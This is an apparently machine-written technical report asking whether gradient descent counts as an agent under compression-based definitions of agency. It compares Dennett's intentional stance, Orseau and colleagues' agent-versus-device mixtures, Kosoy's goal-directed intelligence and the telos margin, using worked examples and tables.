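# Whether gradient descent counts as an agent under compression definitions of agency

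## What does it mean to decide agency by the shortest description?

Gradient descent is the procedure that trains most modern neural networks. It repeatedly makes small changes to a network's adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, to reduce the network's errors. Engineers class it as an optimization algorithm, but they easily slip into speaking as if it had an aim, saying that training "wants" a lower error or "found" a shortcut that nobody intended. Some definitions of agency from philosophy and AI research offer a way to decide whether such talk is literally true. Under these definitions, a system is an agent if the shortest adequate account of its behaviour refers to a goal, and a plain mechanism if an account of how it turns inputs into outputs is shorter.

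Gradient descent is a hard case for such a test because the whole procedure fits in one line of code:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

A programmer could read the line of code for a gradient descent update as "subtract a multiple of the gradient" or as "make the loss smaller". Both readings are fair and take about half a dozen words, so a test that favors the shorter description barely distinguishes between them.

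### The procedure and its parts

The loss, L, is a function that gives every parameter setting a number, lower being better. For a network that labels photographs, it might measure how much probability the network puts on wrong labels. The gradient, ∇L(θ), is the list of slopes of the loss at the current setting, one for each parameter: how steeply the loss would rise if that parameter alone went up a little. The learning rate, η, is a small positive number that scales the step. Together they make the update rule, the formula that gives the next parameters from the current ones:

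θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t))

Suppose gradient descent is minimizing the loss L(θ) = θ²/2, which has a single parameter and its minimum at zero. The slope at θ is θ, so the rule becomes θ(t+1) = (1 − η)θ(t). With a learning rate η of 0.1 and a start at 10, the parameter goes to 9, then 8.1, then 7.29, and the loss falls from 50 to 40.5, then 32.8, then 26.6. After 22 steps the parameter has dropped just below 1, and it keeps shrinking without ever reaching exactly zero.

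If only the learning rate changes, to 2.5, each step multiplies the parameter by −1.5. The parameter goes from 10 to −15 to 22.5, and the loss grows without limit. "Subtract a multiple of the gradient" still predicts every value, but "make the loss smaller" is now false. In this example, the loss falls at every step only if the learning rate η is between 0 and 2 and the parameter doesn't start at zero. The two readings are therefore different hypotheses about the system, even though they agree on the runs that engineers usually care about.

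The system in question is the training procedure that changes the weights, not the trained network, although people call both "the AI". Once training stops, the weights stay fixed and the network simply turns inputs into outputs. Whether that looks like the work of an agent is a separate question. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) shows that the choice of system can change the verdict. It uses a causal definition, unrelated to description length, under which a system is an agent if it would act differently once its actions had different effects. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and reward, the learned policy generally fails this test because it no longer adapts after training, while the training process passes. A compression test may disagree with either verdict, but it also requires choosing which system to examine. Here the system is the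 loop that takes in a gradient and outputs a change to the weights, and its environment is the loss, with the data behind it.

### Treating a thing as if it had goals

The idea behind the compression definitions comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who gave an early statement of it in *Intentional Systems* (1971) and developed it into a set of strategies for prediction in *True Believers* (1981). From the physical stance, one predicts what a thing will do from its material constitution and the laws of physics. From the design stance, one ignores the material and assumes that the thing will work as designed, which is how most people predict when an alarm clock will ring. From the intentional stance, one treats the thing as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its place in the world and its purpose, and predicts that it will act to further those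 desires in the light of those beliefs.

Dennett calls anything that this last strategy predicts "reliably and voluminously" an intentional system, and he holds that being predictable in this way is all it takes to be a believer, whatever is inside the system. He applies the strategy to people and chess computers, and also to clams, thermostats and lightning. An electrician once told him that lightning always wants the best way to ground but sometimes gets fooled into a second-best path. People who train networks similarly say that gradient descent looks for the lowest point of the loss but sometimes gets stuck in a local minimum, a point lower than its surroundings but not the lowest overall. If the electrician's remark makes lightning an agent, theirs presumably makes gradient descent one too.

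That should cause some suspicion. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* restates a well-known argument for why: any behaviour is consistent with maximizing expected utility, given some utility function (a function that scores outcomes by how much an agent values them). The essay's example is a creature that just twitches. We can construct such a function for any system by observing what it does in each situation, then assigning a utility of 1 to doing exactly that and 0 to doing anything else. The system then maximizes its utility perfectly.

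For gradient descent, the contrived function gives 1 if the next parameters equal θ − η∇L(θ) and 0 otherwise. By this standard, gradient descent has the goal of subtracting a multiple of the gradient, even at a learning rate of 2.5, when the loss is exploding. A stone likewise has the goal of falling exactly as it does. The claim that gradient descent maximizes *something* is therefore true but uninformative, because no possible behaviour could have made it false.

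### Charging for the goal

One answer to this objection is to require a short description. To state the contrived function in full, one must state the system's entire input-output rule and then add "and value following this rule". If the rule takes K bits, the contrived goal takes K bits plus a few more, so the plain mechanical description is always a few bits shorter. A goal can give the shorter description only if someone can state it without spelling out the behaviour it is meant to explain. This derivation is this report's own, but it is the natural reading of why the published definitions penalize complex goals. According to *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024), a definition of agency by Kosoy, part of her learning-theoretic research agenda, does this directly by weighing utility functions by their complexity.

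Giving the contrived function a short name, such as U*, doesn't eliminate the information needed to specify it. Dennett (1991) addresses the same trick in *Real Patterns*, which argues that a pattern is really there in some data if some description of the data is more efficient than the bit map, the dot-by-dot listing. His examples are pictures of 900 dots, each needing 900 bits to list. Naming the pictures A to F and sending one letter doesn't count as a more efficient description, because the naming scheme has to be general. A scheme with a name for every possible 900-dot picture needs names up to 900 bits long, which removes the saving. Similarly, a language with a short name for U* and long names for its countless rivals makes "it maximizes U*" short only by moving the information into the language's dictionary.

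Not everyone accepts compressibility as the mark of a real pattern. *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) objects that the practice of data scientists complicates Dennett's view of high-level models as compressed versions of fine-grained behaviour. The philosopher Manolo Martínez and a co-author instead make the idea more precise. They derive a criterion for real patterns from conditional Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest description of some data when other information is already given. Something like that condition matters for gradient descent, where the question is how briefly one can describe the steps, given the gradients the procedure receives.

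### How to count

Description length is the number of bits needed to state a hypothesis and then the data given that hypothesis. Counting the bits for the data prevents a vague hypothesis from being preferred just because it is short. In Dennett's pictures, for example, the underlying pattern is black and white bars, ten dots wide, overlaid with random errors. "Black and white bars" is short, but a receiver who wants the exact picture also needs a list of the wrong dots. By this report's calculation, an efficient list takes about 73 bits if one dot in a hundred is wrong and about 730 bits if one in four is, both less than the 900 bits needed to send the picture dot by dot. If half the dots are wrong, the list takes the full 900 bits, so stating the pattern saves nothing. Similarly, a description based on a goal that predicts behaviour only roughly needs extra bits to correct the wrong predictions.

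The length of the hypothesis itself depends on the language. Kolmogorov complexity is the standard attempt to get around this. Fix a universal computer U, one that can run any program, and define the complexity of a string x as the length of the shortest program that makes U print x:

K_U(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }

A different universal computer V will give different lengths, but only within a fixed amount:

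|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for every x

The constant c depends on the two machines, not on x. It is roughly the length of an interpreter, a program that lets one machine run the other's code. A constant of a few hundred or a few thousand bits makes no practical difference for a long string with a lot of structure, but it can be larger than everything else in a comparison of two one-line descriptions. There is also no general procedure for computing K. Finding a short program gives only an upper bound on K, since a shorter program may exist.

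Accounts differ on how objective such a verdict is. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, and that attributing it to a system indicates only how well a formal model fits that system. Hallgren (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, likewise treats the attribution of agency as a compression that observers choose for its predictive power. Dennett is more of a realist. He considers belief an objective phenomenon, but one that only an observer who adopts the intentional strategy can detect. The additive constant suggests that this dispute matters more for some systems than for others. No reasonable change of language will reverse the order of two descriptions that differ by a million bits, but if they differ by ten, the choice of language may well determine which is shorter.

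Lengths turn into probabilities through a prior that gives each hypothesis H a weight of 2^(−length), so that every extra bit halves it. Bayes' rule then multiplies this weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to the data D:

weight of H after the data ∝ 2^(−length(H)) × P(D | H) = 2^(−[length(H) + log₂(1/P(D | H))])

The bracket on the right is again the description length, the bits for the hypothesis plus the bits for the data, so comparing two hypotheses by probability is the same as comparing them by length.

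The two hypotheses are classes of descriptions. An agent description accounts for a system by the function it optimizes and how well it does so. A device description accounts for it as a mapping from inputs to outputs and mentions no goal. The Bayes factor is the probability of the data under the agent class divided by their probability under the device class. The shortest description in a class usually contributes most of that class's probability, so the logarithm of the Bayes factor is close to the difference in length between the two shortest descriptions. The margin is the number of bits by which the agent description is shorter. If both classes start out equally likely, a margin of 1 bit makes "agent" twice as probable as "device", a margin of 10 bits makes it about a thousand times as probable, and a margin of zero leaves the two equally probable.

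In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) implement this comparison with one weighted mixture of agent descriptions and another of device descriptions. In one of their tests, a triangle on a grid heads straight for a coloured balloon. The triangle's moves take 11.31 nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits) to encode with the agent mixture and 18.16 with the device mixture. The difference is just under 10 bits, or odds of about 940 to 1 for "agent" (this report's conversion).

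### The stone, the thermostat and the go network

Before their formal work, Orseau and colleagues informally discuss three examples from Dennett, without counting bits for any of them.

A falling stone follows a parabola. One could credit it with wanting to reach the ground, but that leaves the shape of the path unexplained: plenty of other curves also end at the ground. Newton's laws give the parabola directly, so the device description wins. (Physics does have a description of the same path that sounds more like a goal, the principle of least action, which complicates the example.)

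The thermostat is a borderline case. It can be described as reacting ("if temperature is below the command, start heating") or as pursuing a goal (keeping the temperature close to the command). The two descriptions are about equally simple, so neither is clearly better.

AlphaGo, DeepMind's go program, contains a policy network that plays at a high level even without searching through possible continuations. The network is as reactive as a thermostat, taking in a board position and outputting a move. But the agent description, "it wants to win at the game of go", is far shorter than a mechanical description, which would consist mostly of an enormous list of seemingly arbitrary weights.

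Gradient descent has something in common with each of these. It resembles the go network in scale, since training a large model changes billions of weights at every step and "it lowers the loss" covers all of those changes in four words. But the weights in AlphaGo's policy network are part of the mechanism, so any description of the mechanism must list them. Gradient descent's mechanism is an update rule that acts on the weights. The rule is the same line of code for one parameter as for a hundred billion, so describing it doesn't require the long list that made the go network such an easy case.

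Gradient descent looks more like the stone when the record of its behaviour includes exact numbers. In the example with L(θ) = θ²/2, a move from 10 to 9 lowers the loss, but so does a move to 4 or to −3, and a perfect minimizer would jump straight to zero. The goal "make the loss smaller" is therefore not enough to predict 9. Predicting 9 also requires knowing that the step equals the slope times 0.1, which is the mechanism again. But this depends on the grain, meaning how finely one records the behaviour. If the record holds only the direction of each step, "toward lower loss" predicts every direction in this run as well as the update rule does, and the stone is no longer a good comparison.

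The remaining case is the thermostat, which reacts simply to a reading and has a simple goal that fits this reaction. Kenton and colleagues count such cases against compression definitions in general, because the policy of a system with only a few possible behaviours already has a very short description, which leaves nothing to compress. Their example is a system that makes a single yes-or-no decision. A training run differs somewhat because its record can be as long as one likes. A thousand steps of the one-parameter example, at 32 bits a step, fill 32,000 bits. A program containing the rule, the starting value and the learning rate could reproduce them in perhaps a few hundred bits (this report's rough estimate). The update rule therefore already provides nearly all of the compression, and an agent description would be shorter only if it saved some of those few hundred bits.

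Gradient descent is also hard to place among the three because Orseau and colleagues set the design stance aside and compare only two kinds of description. Engineers wrote the update rule to lower the loss, and someone who knows this can predict that the loss will fall without attributing a goal to the procedure itself, much as one predicts the alarm clock. A test with only two categories must classify that prediction under "agent" or "device", and for gradient descent it is not obvious which. Its resemblance to a stone, a thermostat or a go network can't settle the matter until someone writes out both descriptions in full and compares their lengths.

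## How do the compression definitions work?

Writing out both descriptions in full requires choosing which devices and goals to allow, how much length each adds to a description, and how to treat a goal that many different behaviours would serve equally well. Published definitions make these choices differently, so the same behaviour can meet one definition and fail another. Most of them describe behaviour as a policy, which is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities for several actions, after every possible history of inputs and earlier actions.

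### Two mixtures and a posterior

The comparison by Orseau and colleagues applies to any system that receives an input x and returns an output y at each time step. A hypothesis about the system has to predict only the outputs. The inputs are given, so neither description has to specify the world that produces them.

A device in this scheme is a function d that takes the history so far and assigns a probability to each possible next output. Each device has a prior weight w_d, the weights add up to 1, and the device mixture averages all the predictions:

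M_d(y | x) = Σ_d w_d · d(y | x)

In the most general version, the devices are all the programs that can make such predictions, and each program of ℓ bits gets the usual weight of 2^(−ℓ). The mixture needs at most ℓ more bits to encode the outputs than any one ℓ-bit program does, however long the record is, so the prior hardly matters with enough data.

An agent description starts from a utility function u, which scores histories, and a model of the environment. Together they fix the expected value of every action, and therefore the set Y* of actions that are best at each point. Real systems make mistakes, so Orseau and colleagues use ε-greedy policies, which take one of the best actions with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε:

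P(y) = (1 − ε) / |Y*| if y is one of the best actions

P(y) = ε / (|Y| − |Y*|) if it is not

Here |Y| is the number of possible actions and |Y*| the number tied for best. The error rate ε is not fixed in advance. The method averages over every value from 0 to 1, which for a record of T steps, with a best action on T₊ of them, contributes the factor

1 / [(T + 1) · C(T, T₊)]

where C(T, T₊) is the number of ways to choose which T₊ steps were the good ones. In bits, the agent description pays log₂(T + 1) to state how many errors there were and log₂ C(T, T₊) to state where they fell. It also pays at every tie and every error to state which action the system took. Take a record of 100 steps with four possible actions and a single best action each time. Blind guessing costs 2 bits a step, or 200 bits. By this report's calculation, a system that never errs costs just under 7 bits, plus the bits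 for its goal, and a system that errs ten times costs about 66. A goal can therefore survive quite a lot of clumsy behaviour.

The agent mixture M_g averages these policies over all the utility functions allowed, each with its own weight. The two mixtures start with a prior probability of one half each, and Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | record) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

This definition requires no minimum margin, so any advantage pushes the probability of "agent" above one half. Orseau and colleagues call the result subjective because it depends on the observer's background knowledge, which enters through the weights.

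The agent description also gets a free service: nobody charges it for working out which actions are best. A device program could contain the same planning routine, so in the general version the device description of an agent is longer by at most the length of that routine. (A speed prior, which charges for computing time as well as length, weakens this limit.)

### Six paths on a grid

Nobody can run a mixture of all programs, so the experiments use small stand-ins. A triangle moves up, down, left or right on a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent mixture contains four goals, one per balloon, each with a reward of 1 for reaching it. The device mixture's predictions depend only on the last move and what is in the cell ahead (a wall, an empty cell or one of the four balloons), which makes 24 contexts. A device is a table with one reaction for each context. The mixture estimates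 these reactions from the record. The first move in a context gets a probability of 1/4, an identical second move gets 2/5, a third gets 3/6, and so on, so consistent reactions soon take few bits to encode.

The results below are in nats, and lower is better. The margins were converted to bits for this report, and a negative margin means the device description is shorter.

| Path | Device | Agent | Margin (bits) |
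|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles, 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | −28.1 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | +9.9 |
| Roundabout route to the blue balloon, 66 steps | 83.53 | 72.04 | +16.6 |
| Following walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | −36.7 |
| Heading for one balloon, then switching to another | 64.49 | 30.30 | +49.3 |
| Random moves, 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | −3.6 |

Blind guessing among four moves takes 1.39 nats a step, or 34.7 nats for the 25 steps of circling. The agent mixture takes more than that because none of its four goals involves going in circles. The device mixture takes about half as much because the triangle reacts the same way each time it returns to the same context.

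Wall-following is the most instructive case. Orseau and colleagues note that this path looks more purposeful than circling, and that one may be tempted to say that the system wants to avoid walls. But a reactive rule, "when there is a wall in front, turn right", already accounts for the path, and once someone has stated it the appearance of agency seems to go away. The device description wins by more than 25 nats. (The paper prints 17.24 for the agent's negative log posterior here. Its own likelihoods imply 25.46, and the verdict is the same either way.)

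However, "avoid walls" was not one of the four goals in the agent mixture, so the 45.55 nats are what it takes to explain wall-following by a desire for balloons. The experiment never compared "avoid walls" with the reactive rule, though the goal would probably have lost. In open space, three or four moves avoid the walls equally well, so the agent description needs extra nats at each step to specify which one the triangle took. With three safe moves that is 1.1 nats a step, so by this report's estimate the agent description would exceed the device's 20.09 nats after 19 steps. A more specific goal, "keep going straight and turn right at walls", would only restate the reactive rule as a desire.

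A verdict can depend heavily on the goals allowed. In the switching path, the triangle heads for one balloon, turns away before reaching it, and goes to another. An agent mixture that holds its goal fixed needs 92.14 nats to describe this path, and the device description is much shorter. When Orseau and colleagues let the agent change its goal, with a probability of 1/(t + 1) at step t, the same path takes 30.30 nats. A verdict of "device" therefore only means that no goal on the list gave a shorter description.

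Blind guessing would take 138.6 nats to encode 100 steps of random movement. Both mixtures take slightly more because they allow for patterns that the path doesn't have. The device mixture takes less than the other, so the posterior for "device" is 0.92, which is fairly high for a path with no pattern of either kind. A margin of a few bits can come entirely from how someone set up the two mixtures.

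### How hard is it to do as well?

Orseau and colleagues ask which description better predicts what the system did. Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, asks how complex a policy has to be to achieve as much. In her original formulation, a policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are a utility function U and a prior ζ (the policy's supposed beliefs about its environment) such that every policy π′ that does at least as well as π by their lights satisfies

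K(π′) ≥ K(U) + D(ζ₀ ‖ ζ) + g

K is Kolmogorov complexity. D(ζ₀ ‖ ζ) is a divergence that measures how far the beliefs attributed to the system, ζ, depart from a universal prior ζ₀, which gives weight to every computable environment and more weight to simpler ones. The beliefs need a separate penalty because one can choose them to fit the behaviour just as easily as one can choose a utility function. For example, any behaviour is rational for a system that believes every alternative leads to disaster.

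The 2023 version, which she calls the algorithmic descriptive agency measure, turns this into a single formula:

g(π) = max over U and M of [ min K(π′) − K(U, M) ]

The minimum runs over all policies π′ that score at least as high as π, and M is the universal machine that defines the prior. To compute g, one proposes a goal and a prior, finds the shortest policy that does at least as well as π, and subtracts the bits needed to describe the proposal from the length of that policy. The outer maximum is the largest such difference over all proposals. Strictly, it is a supremum, a least upper bound that no single goal need attain.

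Suppose a policy takes 5,000 bits to describe, and a goal and prior that seem to fit it take 200. If a 250-bit program scores just as well, this goal gives g = 250 − 200 = 50, and the policy's extra length contributes nothing to its score. If the shortest program that scores as well takes 3,000 bits, the goal gives g = 3,000 − 200 = 2,800. The policy is itself one of the programs compared, so g can never exceed K(π) by more than a constant. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* suggests reading g as roughly how many bits of the policy's description contribute to its agency.

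This rules out the contrived utility function that rewards a system for doing exactly what it does, since the difference is then about zero or negative. It also rules out the utility function that is always 0, because every policy maximizes it, including policies only a few bits long.

A subtler problem arises when a goal is genuine and a program can find the best policy by search. The instruction "find the best policy for U and ζ and follow it" takes only K(U) + K(ζ) bits plus a constant. The shortest policy that does well is then about as short as the goal, so the difference between their lengths nearly vanishes, however impressive the behaviour. For example, suppose 50,000 bytes of code can train a chess network with a billion bytes of weights through self-play. The network's Kolmogorov complexity is at most about 50,000 bytes, because a program can run the training first and then the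 network. A mechanical description of the network therefore doesn't have to list the weights.

Kosoy at first took this to mean that the definition could not work without a penalty for computation, but later corrected herself. Under a universal prior, no program can compute the best policy, so the short instruction cannot be used. AIXI is Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent that predicts with such a prior and always takes the action with the highest expected utility. AIXI's g is infinite because no computable policy matches it. Computable policies can have arbitrarily high g.

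A comment on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* argues that the problem also arises for systems that are very good but not perfect. A program can approximate AIXI, with a number n setting how closely. A gigantic n can take very few bits to describe, since some short formulas grow extremely fast. The program is then a strong optimizer with a short description, so its g is low. The argument is informal, but Kosoy accepted the point in her reply. She expects the unbounded measure to be only a toy model and thinks a realistic one has to take computation into account.

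Her version with computing costs replaces K with a broader complexity C. It treats a policy as the output of a program that first builds a circuit, and the circuit then chooses the actions. C is a weighted sum of five terms:

- the length of the program
- the time the finished circuit takes to act
- the memory it needs
- the time the program takes to build it
- the memory that this takes

The times enter as logarithms. A brute-force search over n bits takes about 2^n steps, so it costs about n, the same as writing the n-bit answer into the program. The condition keeps its form:

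C(π′) ≥ C(U) + D(ζ₀ ‖ ζ) + g

The universal prior ζ₀ now gives each environment a weight that falls as C rises. This penalizes the search shortcut. A program can check for checkmate with little computation, but to play well it has to either search for a long time or store the results of an earlier search, and either option raises C. The drawback is that someone has to set the five weights, which Kosoy does not specify.

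Kosoy doesn't say how large g must be for something to count as an agent, but she clearly wants a wide gap. Because of the additive constant in Kolmogorov complexity, the concept is sharp only when the policy is *much* more complex than its goal. She also sees no canonical way to ascribe a utility function to a rock, and expects the inferred goal to be reasonably stable only when g is large. Even then, the goal won't be unique. She conjectured that AIXI's behaviour determines its utility function up to local rescaling, but this turned out to be false as she stated it, because one can change the utility of what follows an action that the policy never takes.

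### The telos margin

*Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* stays closer to the everyday idea of a shorter description. It starts from the saying that humans are "adaptation executors", creatures that run a collection of evolved habits, rather than utility optimizers. Since any set of habits can be written as a utility function, the essay distinguishes the two by how briefly each form describes the behaviour.

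It compares two lengths. Behaviour complexity is the length of the shortest program that leads from inputs and memory to actions. Utility complexity is the length of the shortest utility function for which that behaviour is optimal, plus what the essay calls specification complexity: the bits needed to single out the actual behaviour from all the others that are optimal for the same utility. If p is the share of algorithmic probability that the actual behaviour has among those others, this takes log₂(1/p) bits. Then

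telos = (behaviour complexity + C) − (utility length + specification bits)

C here is a constant, the extra description length needed to turn a behavioural program into the utility function "act as this program would". It is unrelated to Kosoy's complexity measure.

The specification bits account for vague goals by recording which of the permitted behaviours actually occurred. A utility function that is always 0 is extremely short, but it permits every behaviour, so specifying the actual one takes about as many bits as describing it without a goal. If a goal permits a million equally probable behaviours, specifying one adds only about 20 bits. The ε-greedy agents on the grid also need extra bits to specify their move whenever several moves tie for best.

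In the essay's examples, an AI that maximizes paperclips has an enormous telos because its behaviour adapts to every obstacle, while its goal is little more than a check for paperclips. A pocket calculator has almost no telos because its goal would be to produce the right answer for each input, which is as complex as its behaviour. Humans are somewhere in between. Nobody has computed any of these description lengths, so the ranking is based on intuition.

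Telos can't fall below zero, because the contrived utility function always provides an agent description whose length is the behaviour's complexity plus the constant C. Zero telos therefore means that the agent description is C bits longer than the device description. The margin equals telos minus C (this report's derivation), so a system with a small positive telos may still have a shorter description as a device.

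A commenter on the essay objects that some behaviour fits no utility function. For example, if a system always moves from state A to B, from B to C, and from C back to A, no ranking of the three states makes every move an improvement. The essay's author replies that a utility function over whole *histories* can fit this behaviour by assigning higher utility to histories in which B follows A, and so on. Both are right, because the objection holds only for utility functions over states. Since some behaviour fits none of those, finding one that fits is informative even before we consider its length. We can always find a utility function over histories that fits, so only its length can count against it.

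Telos and g can differ sharply for a goal that is hard to achieve but can be achieved in many ways. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a utility function takes 300 bits, that the shortest behaviour achieving as much as the system does takes 5,000 bits, and that the system's own behaviour is also 5,000 bits long. Suppose it takes 4,000 bits to pick out that behaviour from all those that achieve the goal. If the prior takes almost no bits, g is about 4,700, because every behaviour that does as well takes at least 5,000 bits. Telos is only about 700 plus C, because specifying the behaviour still takes 4,000 bits once the goal is known. So g, Kosoy's measure, can be high even when a system's goal is a poor guide to its exact actions.

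### Measures with no mechanical rival

Some authors measure goal-directedness without putting a device description on the other side of the scale. Their results show why the rival matters.

In *Apparent actions and apparent goal-directedness*, Biehl and Polani (2015) equate goal-directedness with compressibility. They argue that any directedness will show up as a pattern in the observed sequence, and that any pattern makes the sequence compressible. Their measure is l(S) − Z(S), the length of the sequence S minus its length after compression with an ordinary program such as gzip. A ball thrown through the air scores high, because the equations of motion compress its flight path very well.

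Biehl and Polani add a separate test for apparent actions to keep balls from counting as agents. An observer sees an apparent action when the same observation, with the same contents in the observer's memory, is followed by different things at different times, which suggests a hidden cause. They measure apparent actions by the conditional entropy H(S′ | S, M), the uncertainty about the next observation S′ given the present observation S and the memory M. A ball has no apparent actions if the observer remembers its previous position, since two positions fix its momentum. A particle jiggling at random in a fluid has plenty of apparent actions but very little pattern. A thief trying one combination after another on a safe has both, because each attempt starts from the same position and goes differently, and the attempts follow a pattern in which no combination is repeated. Only the test for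 apparent actions excludes the ball, because compressibility alone doesn't distinguish pursuing a goal from following a law of motion.

*Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (2026) cites the opposite criterion, under which an entity is *not* an agent if a short formula describes its behaviour. The paper notes that this conflicts with the view of agents as optimizers, since an ideal optimizer is predictable. It tries to resolve the conflict by identifying the agent with a representation of its accumulated experience. Kosoy's measure and the telos margin, which compare rival descriptions, resolve it more simply. Both require behaviour to have a long description as a mechanism and a short one in terms of a goal, so a short formula counts against agency if it describes the mechanism and in favour if it describes the goal.

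Another proposal compares the length of the goal with the size of the environment, and defines a goal as whatever keeps a policy's description short as the environment grows. A typical lookup table, which lists an action for every observation, grows with the number of observations and is hard to compress. But a policy trained to leave a maze can be derived from a reward procedure that only has to recognize the exit, and the same procedure works for a maze of any size.

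The standard objection is a policy that always does A. Its description is about as short as possible in every environment, but hardly anyone would say that the policy has an aim. Defenders of the proposal accept the example and point out that such a policy does nothing to protect its ability to do A when circumstances threaten it. They also suggest counting only goals about the world beyond the system's own output. Both replies add a condition, much as Biehl and Polani did. A definition that compares the goal description with a rival device description needs no extra condition here, because "always do A" is just as short as a device description. Kosoy's g is then close to zero, and the telos margin can't exceed a few bits plus C.

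Maximum entropy goal-directedness, the measure in MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, keeps the idea of prediction but compares the goal with pure chance. For a given utility function, it considers policies at every level of competence, from the worst possible to the best. At each level it picks the policy with the highest entropy, meaning the one that is as random as it can be while still achieving that much utility on average. It then finds the one among these that best predicts the actual policy π, and subtracts the score of uniformly random choice:

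MEG_U(π) = max over π* of E_π [ Σ_D ( log π*(D | what D depends on) − log(1/|D|) ) ]

The sum runs over the system's decisions D, and |D| is the number of options in each. In the simplest example, a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19 nats. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always goes the other way also scores 0.69, because the measure treats consistent failure as equally unlikely to be an accident.

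MacDermott and colleagues also ran the measure on a grid of 4 by 10 squares with a cliff along one edge and wind that sometimes blows the agent towards it. The agent followed the best policy. As the goal region grew from one square to four, the score for the true reward fell from 37.8 to 21.4 and 16.8, then rose slightly to 18.9. They interpret this to mean that success at an easy task is weaker evidence of deliberate optimization. When they instead searched for the utility function that best predicted the policy, the score stayed between 32 and 36. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, and a narrower goal covering only those squares predicted its path better than the reward it was optimizing. This kind of measure can therefore give strong evidence that an agent has a goal while identifying the wrong one.

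A simple mechanism can score well on MacDermott and colleagues' measure because the measure doesn't compare the agent description with a device description. They acknowledge that every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed with respect to its own actions, given a flexible enough class of utility functions. They handle this by restricting which variables the utility may refer to, for instance allowing positions on the grid but not moves, and they mention penalizing complex utilities as the alternative. The score therefore depends heavily on the choice of variables. They also prove that whenever a system affects a distant outcome only through certain intermediate variables, it scores at least as high for the intermediates as for the outcome, which makes it hard to use the measure to distinguish a final goal from a step towards it.

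Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, examine a machine's internal states and actions instead of comparing predictions. A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent can't see the full state of its environment. A machine passes if its internal states can consistently stand for beliefs about the hidden state, and its actions are optimal given those beliefs and a goal. A very simple machine could pass, because the check is for consistency and doesn't depend on whether a shorter account of the machine exists.

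The definitions that measure a length or a predictive score compare the following quantities:

| Definition | What it measures | What it compares this with | Does it demand a margin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orseau and colleagues | Probability of the record under the agent mixture | Probability under the device mixture | No, any advantage raises the probability of "agent" above one half |
| Kosoy, unbounded | Length of the shortest policy that does at least as well | Length of the goal and prior | Yes, g bits, with a sharp meaning only when g is large |
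| The same measure with computing costs | The same, with time and memory added | Complexity of the goal and prior, with time and memory added | Yes, g again, but it depends on the price of each resource |
| Telos margin | Length of the behaviour, plus C | Length of the goal, plus the bits that single out the behaviour | No fixed amount, but it must exceed C before the agent description is shorter |
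| Biehl and Polani | Length of the raw record | Length of the compressed record | No, but the system must also show apparent actions |
| Short goal in a large environment | Length of the goal | Size of the environment | No fixed amount |
| MacDermott and colleagues | Predictive score of the best goal-based policy | Score of uniformly random choice | No, the score is a matter of degree |

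## How long are the two descriptions of gradient descent?

*Agentic System as Compressor* (2026) describes a two-part code as putting reusable regularities in the hypothesis and leaving sample-specific details in the bits for the data. For gradient descent, the reusable part is the loss plus a rule or a goal, so we can count its bits before recording any steps. No published study seems to have done this count, so the symbol counts, bounds and worked numbers below are original calculations except where a source is named.

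### What the two programs share

A device description of gradient descent is a program with four parts: the loss L, a routine that differentiates it, an instruction to subtract, and the learning rate η. An agent description also has to contain L, because the goal refers to it. It then needs an optimizer, which finds the best step, and some limit on how far one step may go. Writing ℓ for the length of each part in bits,

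margin = [ℓ(L) + ℓ(differentiate) + ℓ(subtract) + ℓ(η)] − [ℓ(L) + ℓ(optimizer) + ℓ(limit)]

The term ℓ(L) appears in both descriptions and cancels, unlike the weights of AlphaGo's policy network, which only the device description had to list. In a large training run, ℓ(L) makes up nearly all of the program's length. A language model's loss compares the network's predictions with the training text, so a full statement of the loss has to include that text, and one gigabyte of text is 8 billion bits before compression. The parts that don't cancel fit on a line or two, so the comparison depends on a few short routines.

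### An objective whose best step is the gradient step

"Make the loss smaller" is too vague to fill in the agent's side of the formula. Vastola, Gershman and Rajan (2025), in *Gradient Descent as Loss Landscape Navigation*, give an objective that is exact. They look for the step Δθ that minimizes the loss after the step plus a penalty on the squared length of the step:

J(Δθ) = L(θ + Δθ) + ‖Δθ‖²/2η

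Then they replace the loss with its straight-line approximation around the current parameters:

J(Δθ) ≈ L(θ) + ∇L(θ)·Δθ + ‖Δθ‖²/2η

The slope of this expression with respect to Δθ is ∇L(θ) + Δθ/η, which is zero only at the gradient descent step, Δθ = −η∇L(θ). This point is the unique minimum because the penalty curves upward in every direction. In the example L(θ) = θ²/2, starting at θ = 10 with η = 0.1, the objective is 50 + 10Δθ + 5Δθ². Its minimum is at Δθ = −1, which moves the parameter to 9.

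The straight-line approximation is essential. If the objective keeps the true loss, the best step from 10 is −10/11, which moves the parameter to 9.09. Changing η in the objective to 1/9 would fix this example, but with two parameters and different curvatures, no single value of η would give the right step for both. Vastola and colleagues show that including the curvature gives a damped version of Newton's method, which takes larger steps where the loss is flat.

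At a learning rate of 2.5, the two objectives give very different best steps from 10. With the true loss, the best step leads to 2.86 and the loss falls. With the approximation, it leads to −15, which is where gradient descent goes. That step lowers the approximate loss by 250 but raises the true loss from 50 to 112.5. So the exact agent description covers even the diverging run, but the goal it assigns to gradient descent is to lower a local approximation of the loss, which can be badly wrong.

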